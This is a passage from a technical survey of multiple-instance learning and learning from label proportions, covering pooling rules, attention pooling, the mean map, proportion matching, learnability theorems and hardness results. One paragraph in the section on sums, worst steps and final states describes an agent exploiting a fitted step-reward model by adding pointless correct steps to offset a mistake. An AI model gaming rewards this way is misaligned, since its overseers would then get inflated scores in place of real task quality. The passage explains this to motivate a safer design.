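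These bags were built to follow the rules. With three concepts and twice as many irrelevant features as relevant ones, even the two-level method fell to 57% on the count rule. Real data rarely come with a known rule, and good accuracy does not show which rule holds. Foulds and Frank point out that several methods that ignore the any-positive rule do very well on the musk data, for which Dietterich and colleagues introduced that rule. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2008) also acknowledge in *Multi-Instance Multi-Label Learning* that it is hard to know which assumption best fits a real task.

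### Every instance contributes

Under the *collective rule*, no instance is special. Xu and Frank, in *Logistic Regression and Boosting for Labeled Bags of Instances*, assume that all instances contribute equally and independently, and average their probabilities:

$$\Pr(Y = 1) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p(x_i).$$

This is the same as picking one instance at random and giving its label to the whole bag. A bag with hidden labels 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 would be positive 40% of the time. In learning from label proportions, the learner sees the 0.4, while here it sees only the result of one draw.

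The collective rule cannot represent the any-positive rule, but a weighted version can approximate it. In the version Foulds and Frank describe, each instance has a positive weight $w(x)$ that depends on its features $x$, and the bag's probability is the weighted average of the instance probabilities $p(x_i)$. Suppose positive instances have weight 100 and probability 1, and negative ones have weight 1 and probability 0. A bag with one positive and four negative instances then has probability $100/104$, or about 96%, while a bag without positives has probability 0.

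Bag labels can also be real numbers. Drug developers, for example, often want to know how strongly a molecule binds, not just whether it does. Foulds and Frank report that Ray and Page proposed in 2001 that one unknown *primary instance* in each bag determines the bag's label through a linear formula, plus noise. Their algorithm picks the instance in each bag that best fits the current line, refits the line to the chosen instances, and repeats. In larger bags, some instance is more likely to fit a wrong line by chance.

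In *Learning Theory for Distribution Regression*, Szabó, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2014) make the opposite assumption, that a bag is a random sample from a distribution and its label depends on the whole distribution. For example, the bag might be a patient's blood tests and the label might be a health indicator. Their method turns each instance into a feature vector, averages the vectors over the bag, and fits a regression to the averages. They prove that its error can fall as fast as if the learner knew every distribution exactly, provided that the true function belongs to the class being fitted and the bags are large enough. The required bag size grows more slowly than the square of the number of bags. Larger bags help because they describe the distribution better. The theorem covers only predictions for bags.

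### One bag under four rules

Take a bag of five instances with hidden labels 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and change one label at a time:

| Rule | Bag label | If a 1 becomes 0 | If a 0 becomes 1 | Single changes that show | Labellings that fit the original bag label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any positive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 31 of 32 |
| Threshold: at least 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 5 | 26 of 32 |
| Count: exactly 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 of 5 | 10 of 32 |
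| Mean | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 5 of 5 | 10 of 32 |

The count rule is as informative as the mean here only because this bag is positive. A negative label under "exactly 2" leaves 22 possible labellings, because it could mean too few positives or too many, while a mean never leaves more than 10. The bag label under the threshold rule changes only when the number of positives crosses the threshold, so with labels 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, changing any one of them would not affect it. Under all four rules, swapping the labels of a positive and a negative instance leaves the bag label unchanged.

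Despite these differences, Sabato and Tishby's bound on the number of bags is the same for all the yes-or-no rules in this table.

When a model learns by small corrections to its predictions, only the highest-scoring instance receives a correction under the maximum, while all instances share it equally under the mean. Under noisy-or, the correction to $p_i$ is proportional to $\prod_{j \ne i}(1 - p_j)$, so once the model assigns one instance a 90% probability of being positive, the corrections to all the others shrink at least tenfold.

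### Combining scores or combining embeddings

A neural network can combine the instances in a bag, a step called *pooling*, at one of two points. An *instance-space* model scores each instance and combines the scores into a bag prediction. An *embedding-space* model turns each instance into a vector of learned features (an *embedding*), combines these vectors into one vector for the bag, and then classifies that vector.

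The order matters when classifying beaches, for example. Suppose an instance-space model gives sand the score $s$ and water the score $w$, then takes the maximum or the mean. Deserts score $s$ and oceans score $w$. A beach scores the larger of the two under the maximum and something in between under the mean, so no cut-off can accept beaches while rejecting both deserts and oceans. An embedding-space model can use one feature for sand and another for water. Taking the maximum of each feature gives (1, 0) for a desert, (0, 1) for an ocean and (1, 1) for a beach, and the final classifier can require both features.

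Wang, Yan and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Multiple Instance Neural Networks*, built both kinds of network and concluded that the embedding-space version classifies bags better. The evidence from the classic benchmarks is thin, however. On the two musk sets and three sets of animal pictures, the basic versions differed by less than one percentage point, with standard errors of 3 to 5 points. Wang and colleagues also tried a pooling function between the mean and the maximum,

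$$\frac{1}{r}\log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{r s_i}\right),$$

which approaches the mean of the scores $s_i$ for small $r$ and their maximum for large $r$.

### Attention pooling

All these pooling functions are fixed in advance, apart from a setting such as $r$. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, let the network learn how much each instance should count:

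1. A network $f$ turns each instance into an embedding, $h_i = f(x_i)$.
2. A second, small network gives each embedding a number, $e_i = w^\top \tanh(V h_i)$, where the vector $w$ and the matrix $V$ are learned.
3. The numbers become positive weights that sum to one, $a_i = e^{e_i} / \sum_j e^{e_j}$.
4. The bag's embedding is the weighted average, $z = \sum_i a_i h_i$.
5. A classifier $g$ turns $z$ into the probability that the bag is positive.

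If five patches have $e_i$ values of 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the first patch gets a weight of 0.83 and the others 0.04 each. All parts train together, using only bag labels. The weights have the same form as in the weighted collective rule, with $w(x_i) = e^{e_i}$, but they average embeddings instead of probabilities. A *gated* variant multiplies the $\tanh$ term by a second learned term, because $\tanh$ is almost linear for small inputs. *Multi-instance Learning as Downstream Task of Self-Supervised Learning-based Pre-trained Model* (2025) still uses this formula. Other methods compute the weights differently. For example, DSMIL, described in *Mixed Models with Multiple Instance Learning* (2023), bases them on each instance's similarity to the highest-scoring one.

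Ilse and colleagues compared pooling methods on two small sets of tissue images. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly:

| Pooling | Breast cancer (58 images) | Colon cancer (100 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of instance scores | 61.4 | 84.2 |
| Mean of instance scores | 67.2 | 77.2 |
| Maximum of embeddings | 60.7 | 82.4 |
| Mean of embeddings | 74.1 | 86.0 |
| Attention | 74.5 | 90.4 |
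| Gated attention | 75.5 | 89.8 |

Attention is clearly ahead on colon cancer, but on breast cancer its advantage over the mean of embeddings is within the error. A colon image is positive if it contains at least one cell nucleus of a certain type, so the labels follow the any-positive rule exactly. Taking the maximum of instance scores matches this rule, yet averaging embeddings classified more images correctly. Accurate bag predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model combines instances in the way that produced the labels.

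Attention pooling cannot represent every function of a bag that ignores order when bags vary in size, although Ilse and colleagues suggest it could. If every instance in a bag appears twice, each copy gets half the weight and $z$ stays the same. The model therefore gives the same output for a bag with one positive and one negative as for a bag with two copies of each, so it cannot represent a rule such as "at least two positives". The network also no longer produces a score for each instance. Ilse and colleagues offer the attention weights as a substitute, but these may not be correct instance scores.

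### Sums, worst steps and final states

Carbonneau and colleagues compare the result of a chess game to a bag label and describe good moves in bad games as label noise. Such moves are noise only under some rules linking moves to the result. If the score is a sum over the moves, a lost game can contain good moves without any label noise.

Suppose an agent takes four steps, makes a mistake in step 2 and repairs it in step 3. If a right step scores 1 and a wrong step scores 0, the steps score 1, 0, 1, 1. A judge who adds up these scores reports 3, one who fails any episode with a mistake reports 0, and one who looks only at the final state reports a success. If the learner assumes that the success describes the worst step, it will conclude that all four steps were right, including step 2. If it assumes that the failure describes the final state, it will conclude that the final state was wrong,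 although the agent had repaired the mistake.

A final-state verdict also depends on order, which the rules in this section ignore. Carbonneau and colleagues mention videos of a person taking or leaving a package. If one video is the other played backwards, the two bags contain identical frames. A pooling model can separate them only if the instances carry information about time, such as a step number. (A reward that depends on earlier steps, as the value of a repair does, needs more than a step number.)

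A sum fitted to worst-step verdicts can be wrong even when it matches all the data. Suppose all the recorded solutions have four steps and at most one mistake, and the verdict is 1 for a flawless solution and 0 otherwise. A model that gives every correct step a reward of $1/4$ and every mistake $-3/4$ reproduces all the verdicts. But it gives an eight-step solution with one mistake a total of $7/4 - 3/4 = 1$, the same as a flawless four-step solution. An agent that maximises this total can make up for a mistake by adding correct but pointless steps. Noisy-or, with mistakes as the positives, prevents this. If step $h$ is a mistake with probability $p_h$, the predicted chance of a flawless solution is $\prod_h (1 - p_h)$, which an extra step can never increase.

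## Learning from label proportions and when proportions are enough (2005 to 2026)

Suppose 73% of the voters in district A chose a certain party, 25% in district B and 85% in district C. The any-positive rule labels all three districts "yes", which is useless for predicting how a single person voted. The percentages are much more informative. Kück and de Freitas (2005) used this example in *Learning about individuals from group statistics* to introduce the problem later called learning from label proportions. Their model treats each voter's label as unknown and the published fraction as a noisy measurement of the true fraction.

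To find out how much the fractions add, they generated 600 points, a cluster of positives inside a wide cloud of negatives, and divided them into 75 bags of 8. Only 13 bags contained any positives. A classifier trained on the fractions reached an AUC of 0.922, compared with 0.885 for a similar model trained on any-positive labels. (AUC is the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative.) Rough fractions also helped in a test with 200 photographs cut into regions. They did not know what share of a photograph's regions showed a given object, such as a fox, so they guessed $1/w$ for a photograph with $w$ annotation words. For most kinds of object, this produced better region classifiers than yes-or-no labels.

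Musicant, Christensen and Olson (2007) encountered the same problem in mass spectrometry, where their training data had output values only for groups of inputs. They adapted several standard methods to it, including nearest neighbours and neural networks, and covered numerical labels as well as classes.

### Solving for the class averages

The *mean map* method of Quadrianto, Smola and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating Labels from Label Proportions*, which they first presented in 2008, comes with a clear condition for when proportions are enough. It assumes that each class looks the same in every bag. Positives in one bag come from the same distribution as positives in another, and so do negatives, so the bags differ only in how they mix the two. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the averages of some feature over all positives and all negatives. Apart from sampling error, a bag with proportion $\alpha$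 then has the average

$$\bar x = \alpha\,\mu_+ + (1-\alpha)\,\mu_-.$$

Take two bags with proportions 0.8 and 0.3 and averages 2.6 and 1.6:

$$0.8\,\mu_+ + 0.2\,\mu_- = 2.6, \qquad 0.3\,\mu_+ + 0.7\,\mu_- = 1.6.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $0.5(\mu_+ - \mu_-) = 1$, so the class averages are 2 apart, with $\mu_+ = 3$ and $\mu_- = 1$.

If both bags had the same proportion, the two equations would have the same left-hand side, and no amount of data could separate $\mu_+$ from $\mu_-$. With more than two classes, the method needs at least as many bags as classes, and the table of proportions must have full column rank, meaning that no class's column is a weighted sum of the others. If there are more bags than classes, the learner finds the class averages that best fit all the equations.

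Nearly equal proportions are almost as bad as equal ones. With proportions 0.52 and 0.48, the bag averages in the example would be 2.04 and 1.96. An error of +0.1 in their difference would change the estimated gap between the classes from 2 to 4.5, and an error of −0.1 would change it to −0.5. With proportions 0.8 and 0.3, an error of the same size would change the estimate by only 0.2.

Class averages are enough to train some classifiers. In logistic regression with labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and weights $\theta$, the quantity to maximise can take the form

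$$\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i) = \theta \cdot \sum_i y_i x_i \;-\; \sum_i \log\left(e^{\theta \cdot x_i} + e^{-\theta \cdot x_i}\right).$$

The last sum contains no labels, and computing the first requires only the total $\sum_i y_i x_i$, which the learner can estimate from the class averages and the overall share of positives. Quadrianto and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate shrinks at the same rate as it would with a labelled sample, provided that the bags grow as fast as that sample.

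One example is a spam filter that learns from a folder of pure spam and an inbox that is 10% spam. The filter has no pure sample of legitimate mail, but it can compute the average for legitimate mail by subtracting the spam's contribution from the inbox average.

The method can give badly wrong estimates if a class looks different in different bags. Suppose that in the example the positives in the second bag average 4 instead of 3. That bag's average becomes 1.9, and the equations give $\mu_+ = 2.88$ and $\mu_- = 1.48$. The estimate for positives is lower than their average in either bag. With two bags and two classes the equations always have a solution, so the problem can't be detected from the data. Episodes probably violate the assumption often, since a good move in a winning position may not look like a good move in a losing one.

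### Pairing bags

The solution for the two bags is a weighted difference of their averages:

$$\mu_+ = 1.4\,\bar x_1 - 0.4\,\bar x_2, \qquad \mu_- = 1.6\,\bar x_2 - 0.6\,\bar x_1.$$

The same weights work for any number the learner can compute for each instance, such as the loss a classifier would incur if the instance were positive. Applied to that loss, the first formula gives the classifier's average loss on true positives, and the second does the same for negatives.

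Scott and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Label Proportions*, built a training method from this idea. They describe the two bags as a *mutual contamination model*, in which each bag is a sample of one class contaminated by the other. Labelling everything in the first bag positive and everything in the second negative makes 20% of the first bag's labels and 30% of the second's wrong. The weights correct for these errors and give an unbiased estimate of the *balanced error rate*, the mean of the error rates on positives and negatives. The method works with many kinds of loss and classifier, while the mean map needs a model in which the labels enter only through an average.

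When there are many bags, Scott and Zhang group them into pairs, choosing the pairs that maximize the sum of the squared differences between their label proportions. They weight each pair in proportion to its squared difference, so a pair with a difference of 0.5 counts 100 times as much as one with a difference of 0.05.

Small bags are hard to learn from because their observed proportions are noisy. If two districts have 45% and 55% support for a party, samples of 8 voters from each put them in the wrong order 26% of the time. Scott and Zhang therefore merge small bags into larger ones. They compare small bags two at a time, put the one with the higher proportion into a large "positive" bag and the other into a large "negative" bag, and then pair the large bags. They prove that the resulting classifier approaches the lowest possible balanced error as the number of bags grows, even if the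 original bags stay small. The proof requires the underlying proportions to vary between bags.

*Learning from Label Proportions by Learning with Label Noise* (Zhang, Wang and Scott, 2022) extended the approach to $C$ classes by taking bags in groups of $C$. The network learns to predict, through its class probabilities, which bag in the group an instance came from. For example, if two bags are 0.8 and 0.3 positive and the overall share of positives is 0.5, a positive instance comes from the first bag with probability 0.64 and a negative one with probability 0.16. If the network gives an instance a probability $p$ of being positive, its predicted probability for the first bag is $0.64p + 0.16(1-p)$. Training this prediction to match the true bags pushes $p$ towards the right value.

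In this approach, the proportions in a group must be linearly independent, and the overall class shares must lie strictly inside the range that mixtures of the group's bags can produce. For example, no mixture of two bags with 80% and 30% positives has 90% positives. Real groups often break this condition, so practical versions use approximate class shares for each group.

The measured gains depend heavily on the network. With bags of 32 small photographs from CIFAR-10, which covers ten kinds of object, the better practical version reached 80% accuracy using a wide residual network, while proportion matching reached 43%. With ResNet-18, another common network, proportion matching led by 78% to 66% and lost its lead only when bags grew to 512.

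### Random bags

Many experiments on label proportions create bags by randomly splitting an ordinary labelled data set. Scott and Zhang criticise this practice because it gives all the bags the same expected proportion. As the bags grow, their proportions converge to the proportion in the whole data set, and the mean map equations have no unique solution when all the bags have the same proportion.

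Random bags of a fixed size still contain information, because their proportions differ by chance. If half the population is positive, the proportions of bags of 100 have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A bag with more positives has an average closer to $\mu_+$, so over many bags, a plot of the averages against the proportions forms a line with slope $\mu_+ - \mu_-$. The assumption that each class looks the same in every bag holds automatically, because chance alone decides which instances share a bag.

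The effect of larger bags on the slope estimate depends on why the proportions vary between bags. In random bags of size $k$, the spread of the proportions and the scatter of the bag averages around the regression line both shrink as $1/\sqrt{k}$. These effects cancel, so $m$ bags determine the slope about as well as $m$ labelled instances would, whatever the bag size. If the bags come from populations with different shares of positives, the spread of the proportions does not shrink, so larger bags improve the estimate.

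Scott and Zhang tested the effect of bag size on census data, drawing the bags' label proportions evenly between 0 and 0.5. They kept the total at 8,192 people and increased the bag size from 8 to 512, which left only 16 bags. The AUC of their method barely fell, from 0.873 to 0.867. InvCal, an older method that treats each bag's average as a single instance with the proportion as its label, fell from 0.872 to 0.726. Varied proportions thus make large bags usable, but only with a method that exploits them.

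### Matching proportions

Proportion matching fits the average prediction in each bag to the bag's known proportion. It needs no pairs and no estimates of class averages, and most later methods for neural networks build on it.

*∝SVM for Learning with Label Proportions* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2013) applies a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes, to learning from label proportions. The method searches for the hidden labels and the boundary together, so that the labels agree with the proportions and the boundary separates the classes widely. One of its two algorithms alternates between fitting the boundary to the current labels and revising the labels. The other solves a simplified convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

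When several labellings fit the proportions, it is sensible to prefer one with a wide gap, but the gap is not evidence about the labels. In Scott and Zhang's comparison, the alternating version's AUC fell from 0.859 with bags of 8 to 0.688 with bags of 512. Researchers still develop methods that guess the hidden labels. *Robust Label Proportions Learning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2025) separates confident guesses from doubtful ones before training the final classifier.

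A model can match the label proportion of every bag exactly and still label instances incorrectly. If half the instances in a bag are positive, reversing every label leaves the proportion unchanged, and predicting 0.5 for every instance also matches it. When proportions vary between bags, a sufficiently flexible network can still match them by memorising which bag each training instance belongs to and predicting that bag's proportion for every instance in it, such as 0.8 in one bag and 0.3 in another.

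Scott and Zhang constructed a subtler failure. Let a single feature lie between 0 and 1. Negatives are spread evenly, while positives become more common towards 1, with density $2x$, and the two classes are equally frequent. The best rule calls an instance positive if $x > 0.5$, because positives are more common there. But a rule with threshold $t$ matches a proportion of one half only if half of all instances lie below $t$:

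$$\tfrac12\left(t + t^2\right) = \tfrac12, \qquad t = \frac{\sqrt5 - 1}{2} \approx 0.62.$$

Even with an infinitely large bag, proportion matching chooses the wrong threshold, though here the error rises only from 37.5% to 38.2%. The example shows that matching can settle on the wrong classifier, but not that it usually does much harm. A model that predicts probabilities instead of yes or no can avoid this bias because the true probabilities average to one half over the bag, but a constant prediction of 0.5 has the same average.

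### When accurate proportions imply accurate labels

The 2014 paper by Yu and colleagues splits the problem in two. Its first theorem covers predicting the proportions of new bags. Let $v$ be the VC dimension of the instance classifiers. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average proportion error on new bags exceeds that on the training bags by at most $\varepsilon$ if the number of bags satisfies

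$$m \ge \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\left(2v \ln\frac{12k}{\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right).$$

For $v = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 940,000 bags of 10 or 1.5 million bags of 1,000. The constants are surely too large to be a practical guide, but the number of bags grows only logarithmically with $k$, as in Sabato and Tishby's bound. The proof uses their tools.

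For random bags, this is less impressive than it sounds, because larger bags have more predictable proportions. If half the population is positive, guessing "50%" for every bag of 1,000 is typically off by less than 2 percentage points, even without knowing anything about the instances.

In the second half of the paper, Yu and colleagues give three sets of conditions under which a classifier that predicts proportions well also labels instances well.

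**Nearly pure bags.** If at least a fraction $1-\eta$ of the $k$ instances in a bag share one label, and the classifier predicts the bag's proportion of positives to within $\varepsilon$, then it labels at least a fraction $1 - 2\eta - \varepsilon$ of the instances correctly. A mostly positive bag has at most $\eta k$ negatives, so there are at most $\eta k$ false positives. Because the predicted proportion is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, false negatives can outnumber false positives by at most $\varepsilon k$. With 95% purity and proportions accurate to 2 percentage points, at least 88% of the labels are correct. When half the instances are positive, the bound is at most zero and guarantees nothing.

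**Independent instances and the right overall share.** Here the instances in a bag are independent draws from one distribution, and the classifier calls the correct share of that distribution positive. False positives are then as common as false negatives. Each instance adds 1, −1 or 0 to the difference between the predicted and true counts, with mean 0 and variance equal to the instance error $L$. Since the variances of independent instances add up,

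$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\alpha - \alpha)^2\big] = \frac{L}{k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L = k\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\alpha - \alpha)^2\big],$$

where $\hat\alpha$ is the predicted proportion. With bags of 50, a typical proportion error of 0.02 means that 2% of instances have the wrong label, while a typical error of 0.1 means that 50% do. Yu and colleagues plot a related exact formula and find the same pattern, with instance error growing roughly in line with the bag size and with the square of the proportion error. The result extends to bags from several populations if the classifier has the right share in each of them.

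**Random selection from a finite population.** In this setting, each member of a population enters a bag independently with the same small probability. If the bags are large enough and a classifier's proportion errors rarely exceed $\varepsilon$, it mislabels at most a fraction of order $\varepsilon^2 k$ of the population, where $k$ is now the expected bag size.

The second condition also explains why learning can work with random bags from a half-positive population but not with bags that are all exactly half positive. A random bag of 4 will sometimes contain three positives. A classifier with every label reversed then predicts a proportion of 0.25 instead of 0.75, so the error can be detected.

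Yu and colleagues tested the proportion-fitting support vector machine on census records of 32,561 people, where the hidden label was whether someone earned more than \$50,000. They put everyone with the same value of one attribute into one bag. The baseline gives each person the majority label of their bag:

| Attribute that defines the bags | Bags | Error of the learned classifier (%) | Error of the baseline (%) |
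|---|---|---|---|
| Native country | 41 | 18.8 | 24.0 |
| Education | 16 | 19.6 | 22.3 |
| Occupation | 15 | 18.2 | 24.3 |
| Relationship in the household | 5 | 18.6 | 24.2 |
| Race | 5 | 24.0 | 24.3 |

Five very large bags were enough in one case but almost useless for race. Yu and colleagues attribute the poor result to the bags containing very similar people, which makes most of the bags redundant. The good results are encouraging because the conditions in the theorems, though sufficient, are evidently not always necessary. These bags are neither random nor nearly pure, and high earners in one occupation surely differ from those in another.

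### What other aggregate labels leave undetermined

Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a general way to learn from aggregate labels. A model gives each instance a probability for every possible label. The probability of the observed bag label is then the total probability of all hidden label sequences that would produce it. Training maximises this probability.

Some aggregate labels cannot fully determine the hidden labels. If the learner knows only whether two pictures belong to the same class, a classifier that swaps cats and dogs fits the data as well as the correct one. Zhang and colleagues show that such data can at best identify the classifier up to a *permutation*, a renaming of the classes. The same is true of triplets, in which the learner knows which of two instances is more similar to a third. If the learner knows only the difference between two numerical labels, adding the same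 constant to every prediction does not change how well the predictions fit the data.

A little extra information removes these ambiguities, so they are mild compared with the failures of proportion matching. *A Universal Unbiased Method for Classification from Aggregate Observations* (2023) recommends using a small labelled validation set to match the classifier's groups to the class names. One labelled example per class would be enough if the classifier had grouped the instances perfectly. One known value is enough to fix a constant. Proportions usually avoid the naming problem, since swapping the classes turns 0.8 into 0.2, but they don't if every bag has the proportion 0.5.

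### Scoring the count instead of the average

Maximising the probability of the bag label can also help stop predictions from all drifting towards the bag's average. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this drift *over-smoothing* in *Learning from Label Proportions via Proportional Value Classification*. Their method computes the probability of every possible number of positives in the bag and trains the network to make the observed number likely.

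Take a bag of two instances, one of them positive. If the network predicts probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the probability of exactly one positive is

$$p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2.$$

In a bag of two with one positive, predicting 0.5 for both items gives the correct average, but gives the observed count a probability of 0.5. Predicting 0.9 and 0.1 raises that probability to 0.82, and predicting 1 and 0 raises it to 1. In a bag of four with two positives, predicting 0.5 throughout gives the correct count a probability of 6/16. The training loss therefore rewards confident predictions, which proportion matching does not.

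Ma and colleagues prove that the probabilities of all the counts determine the set of instance probabilities. They expand the product

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k} \big(p_j z + 1 - p_j\big)$$

as a polynomial in $z$. The coefficient of $z^t$ is the probability of exactly $t$ positives, and the roots, $1 - 1/p_j$, reveal the values of $p_j$. They do not reveal which instance has which value. The predictions 0 and 1 are as good for one bag as 1 and 0, so the method still relies on other bags, and on similar instances getting similar predictions, to put the labels in the right places. The calculation also assumes that the hidden labels are independent given the features.

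Summing over the label sequences one by one would take $2^k$ terms. Ma and colleagues instead multiply the factors with the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm for such products, in time proportional to $k \log k$. With several classes, they treat each in turn as the positive one. In their timings, their method took about as long to train as proportion matching.

They compared the method with five earlier ones, including proportion matching. The table gives the percentage of single test images that each classified correctly after training on random bags:

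| Images | Bag size | Proportion matching | Best of the five earlier methods | Proportional value classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-MNIST (Japanese characters) | 4 | 93.2 | 96.4 | 96.6 |
| | 128 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 96.4 |
| F-MNIST (clothing) | 4 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| | 128 | 66.8 | 75.8 | 87.2 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 4 | 92.5 | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| | 128 | 43.2 | 50.9 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 4 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.3 |
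| | 128 | 49.2 | 51.4 | 76.0 |

The new method has little or no advantage with bags of 4, but it leads by 11 to 43 points with bags of 128. Much of the earlier methods' drop in performance with bigger bags apparently came from their training losses, not from missing information in the labels. The size of the gain is less certain, because all the methods shared the same training settings, and the results of Zhang, Wang and Scott show that proportion matching can vary greatly from one network to another.

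Ma and colleagues also formed bags from clusters of similar images, and bags with deliberately varied class proportions. At bag size 128, proportion matching did better on both kinds than on random bags for all four image datasets, as one would expect if differences between bags carry the information. Proportional value classification still did much better, with 78% and 76% on CIFAR-10.

The theory behind the new method is weaker than these results. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best predictions for a bag have the correct set of probabilities. It also proves that the error of the learned count predictions shrinks as the number of bags grows. Both theorems are about bags, and neither bounds the instance risk.

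## When learning from proportions is computationally hard (2017 to 2024)

Yu and colleagues proved how many bags are enough to predict proportions, but their bound gives no method for finding a classifier that matches the training bags. Trying every labelling is feasible only for the smallest problems. By Sauer's lemma, linear classifiers on 20 features can label 1,000 instances in up to about $10^{44}$ ways.

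Whether the data contain enough information is a separate question from whether a fast algorithm can use it. A set of $n$ bags of size $k$ never contains more information than $nk$ labelled instances would, and *Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions* (2024) gives a class of classifiers for which the bags contain just as much.

Learning from proportions is computationally harder because a proportion doesn't determine which instances are positive. For a linear classifier, each labelled instance gives one inequality, which puts the instance on a known side of the boundary, and linear programming solves thousands of inequalities quickly. In a bag of two instances with one positive, the instances are on opposite sides of the boundary, but either could be the positive one. A hundred such bags can be labelled in $2^{100}$ ways.

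### One bag and a hidden parity

Fish and Reyzin (2020), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Label Proportions*, a corrected and extended version of a 2017 paper, studied the case of a single large bag. The learner receives unlabelled instances from an unknown distribution and the share of positives among them. It must return a classifier whose share of positives on the whole distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the true share, but it does not have to label individual instances correctly. This would be trivial if the learner could return any classifier, because it could label each instance positive at random with the observed frequency. Fish and Reyzin therefore require *proper* learning, in which the returned classifier must come from the same hypothesis class as the true one.

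One of their classes is the *parity functions*, each of which equals 1 when an odd number of the bits in some fixed subset of its input are 1. Parities are easy to learn from ordinary labelled examples, because each example gives a linear equation in arithmetic where $1 + 1 = 0$, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations. If each label is flipped at random with probability $\eta$, elimination no longer works. The best algorithm that Fish and Reyzin cite for this problem takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ steps for $n$ bits, and researchers presume that no fast algorithm exists.

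Fish and Reyzin proved that a fast learner from proportions would solve the noisy problem. With $\eta = 0.1$ and 1,000 noisy examples, whose inputs are uniformly random, the reduction works as follows:

1. Keep only the examples with the noisy label 1. About 500 remain, and about 450 of those are truly positive.
2. Delete the labels. The result is an unlabelled bag in which about 90% of the instances are positive.
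3. Give the bag and its proportion to the learner. The true parity is positive on 90% of the bag's distribution, while every other parity is positive on half of it, or on none if its subset of bits is empty. A learner that gets the share right to within 20 percentage points must therefore return the true parity.
4. Since nobody knows the exact proportion, run the learner once for each possible value, 0/500, 1/500 and so on. Then check every parity it returns against the original noisy labels. The true one disagrees with about 10% of them, and any other with about 50%.

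Here a single number, 90%, is enough to identify one parity among $2^n$ candidates, so the only difficulty is computing the answer from the data. The result depends on the constructed distribution, which gives the hidden parity more positives than negatives. Under the uniform distribution the task is trivial, because every parity except the empty one has exactly half positives, so any of them gives the right proportion.

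Fish and Reyzin also showed that learning *monotone ORs* from proportions is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for it would imply RP = NP, as would one for learning rectangles from arbitrary bags. A monotone OR labels an example positive if at least one of several chosen features is 1, so its positive examples are the union of the sets that have each chosen feature. Matching a proportion means choosing features so that this union has exactly the right size, which is computationally hard. Monotone ANDs are NP-hard to learn for a similar reason.

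Without a time limit, learning in the one-bag model is easier than ordinary PAC learning. Every class with finite VC dimension is learnable, and so are some classes with infinite VC dimension, such as the finite sets of natural numbers. (For finite subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, the standard axioms of set theory do not settle whether the class is learnable.) With a time limit, the one-bag model is harder for classes of finite VC dimension. If NP ≠ RP, any such class with a fast learner from proportions also has a fast proper PAC learner. Parities and monotone ORs have fast PAC learners but, under the hardness assumptions, no fast learners from proportions.

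The proof that a proportion learner can be used for PAC learning relies on weighting the examples. If 4 of 10 labelled examples are positive, the sampling distribution gives each positive a weight of 10 and each negative a weight of 1. The positives then have 40 of the 46 units of weight. A classifier can reach exactly 40 only by accepting all four positives and no negatives, since three positives and all six negatives come to 36. A classifier with the right proportion therefore labels all ten examples correctly.

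With other distributions, matching the label proportion guarantees much less. Fish and Reyzin give a fast learner for linear classifiers when the features are uniformly random bits. It chooses a random direction, then slides a plane along it until the right share of the sample lies on the positive side. This meets their definition of learning, but the direction does not depend on the labels, so the classifier may be useless for labeling single instances.

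### Linear classifiers and many bags

Fish and Reyzin expected more positive results when the learner has many bags, but for linear classifiers the worst case is hard even with bags of two. In *Learnability of Linear Thresholds from Label Proportions* (2021), Saket calls a bag *satisfied* if a classifier predicts the right number of positives in it. The task is to find a linear classifier that satisfies as many bags as possible, given that some linear classifier satisfies them all. When every bag is a single instance, linear programming satisfies all of them, and even a constant answer (all positive or all negative, whichever is better) satisfies at least half. With bags of two, a constant answer satisfies no *mixed* pair, which has one positive and one negative.

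Saket's algorithm starts from products. Let $w$ be the weights of the unknown classifier, with a constant feature added to each instance so that the boundary passes through the origin. Then

$$(w \cdot x_1)(w \cdot x_2) < 0$$

for a mixed pair, and the product is positive for a pair with equal labels. These conditions are quadratic in $w$. Replacing the products of weights by the entries of a matrix makes the conditions linear and gives a *semidefinite program*, a convex problem that computers can solve quickly. From the solution, the algorithm computes a new vector for every instance. The vectors of a mixed pair are more than 90 degrees apart, and those of an equal pair less than 90 degrees. A random plane through the origin separates two vectors with a probability proportional to the angle between them, so it satisfies at least half of the mixed pairs on average. The better of the plane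 and its reverse also satisfies at least a quarter of the equal pairs.

Linear programming offers an alternative, since bags with equal labels reveal the label of every instance in them. It satisfies all of those bags and possibly none of the mixed ones. If a share $u$ of the bags is mixed, the two methods satisfy at least

$$\frac{u}{2} + \frac{1-u}{4} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-u.$$

The larger of the two values is smallest at $u = 3/5$, where both equal $2/5$. This $2/5$ is Saket's guarantee for bags of size at most two.

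If all the bags are mixed pairs, the guarantee is $1/2$, and Saket proved that doing noticeably better is NP-hard. The problem remains NP-hard even if a monotone OR satisfies every bag, and even if the algorithm may return any function of a constant number of linear classifiers.

In Saket, *Algorithms and Hardness for Learning Linear Thresholds from Label Proportions* (2022), the results extend to larger bags:

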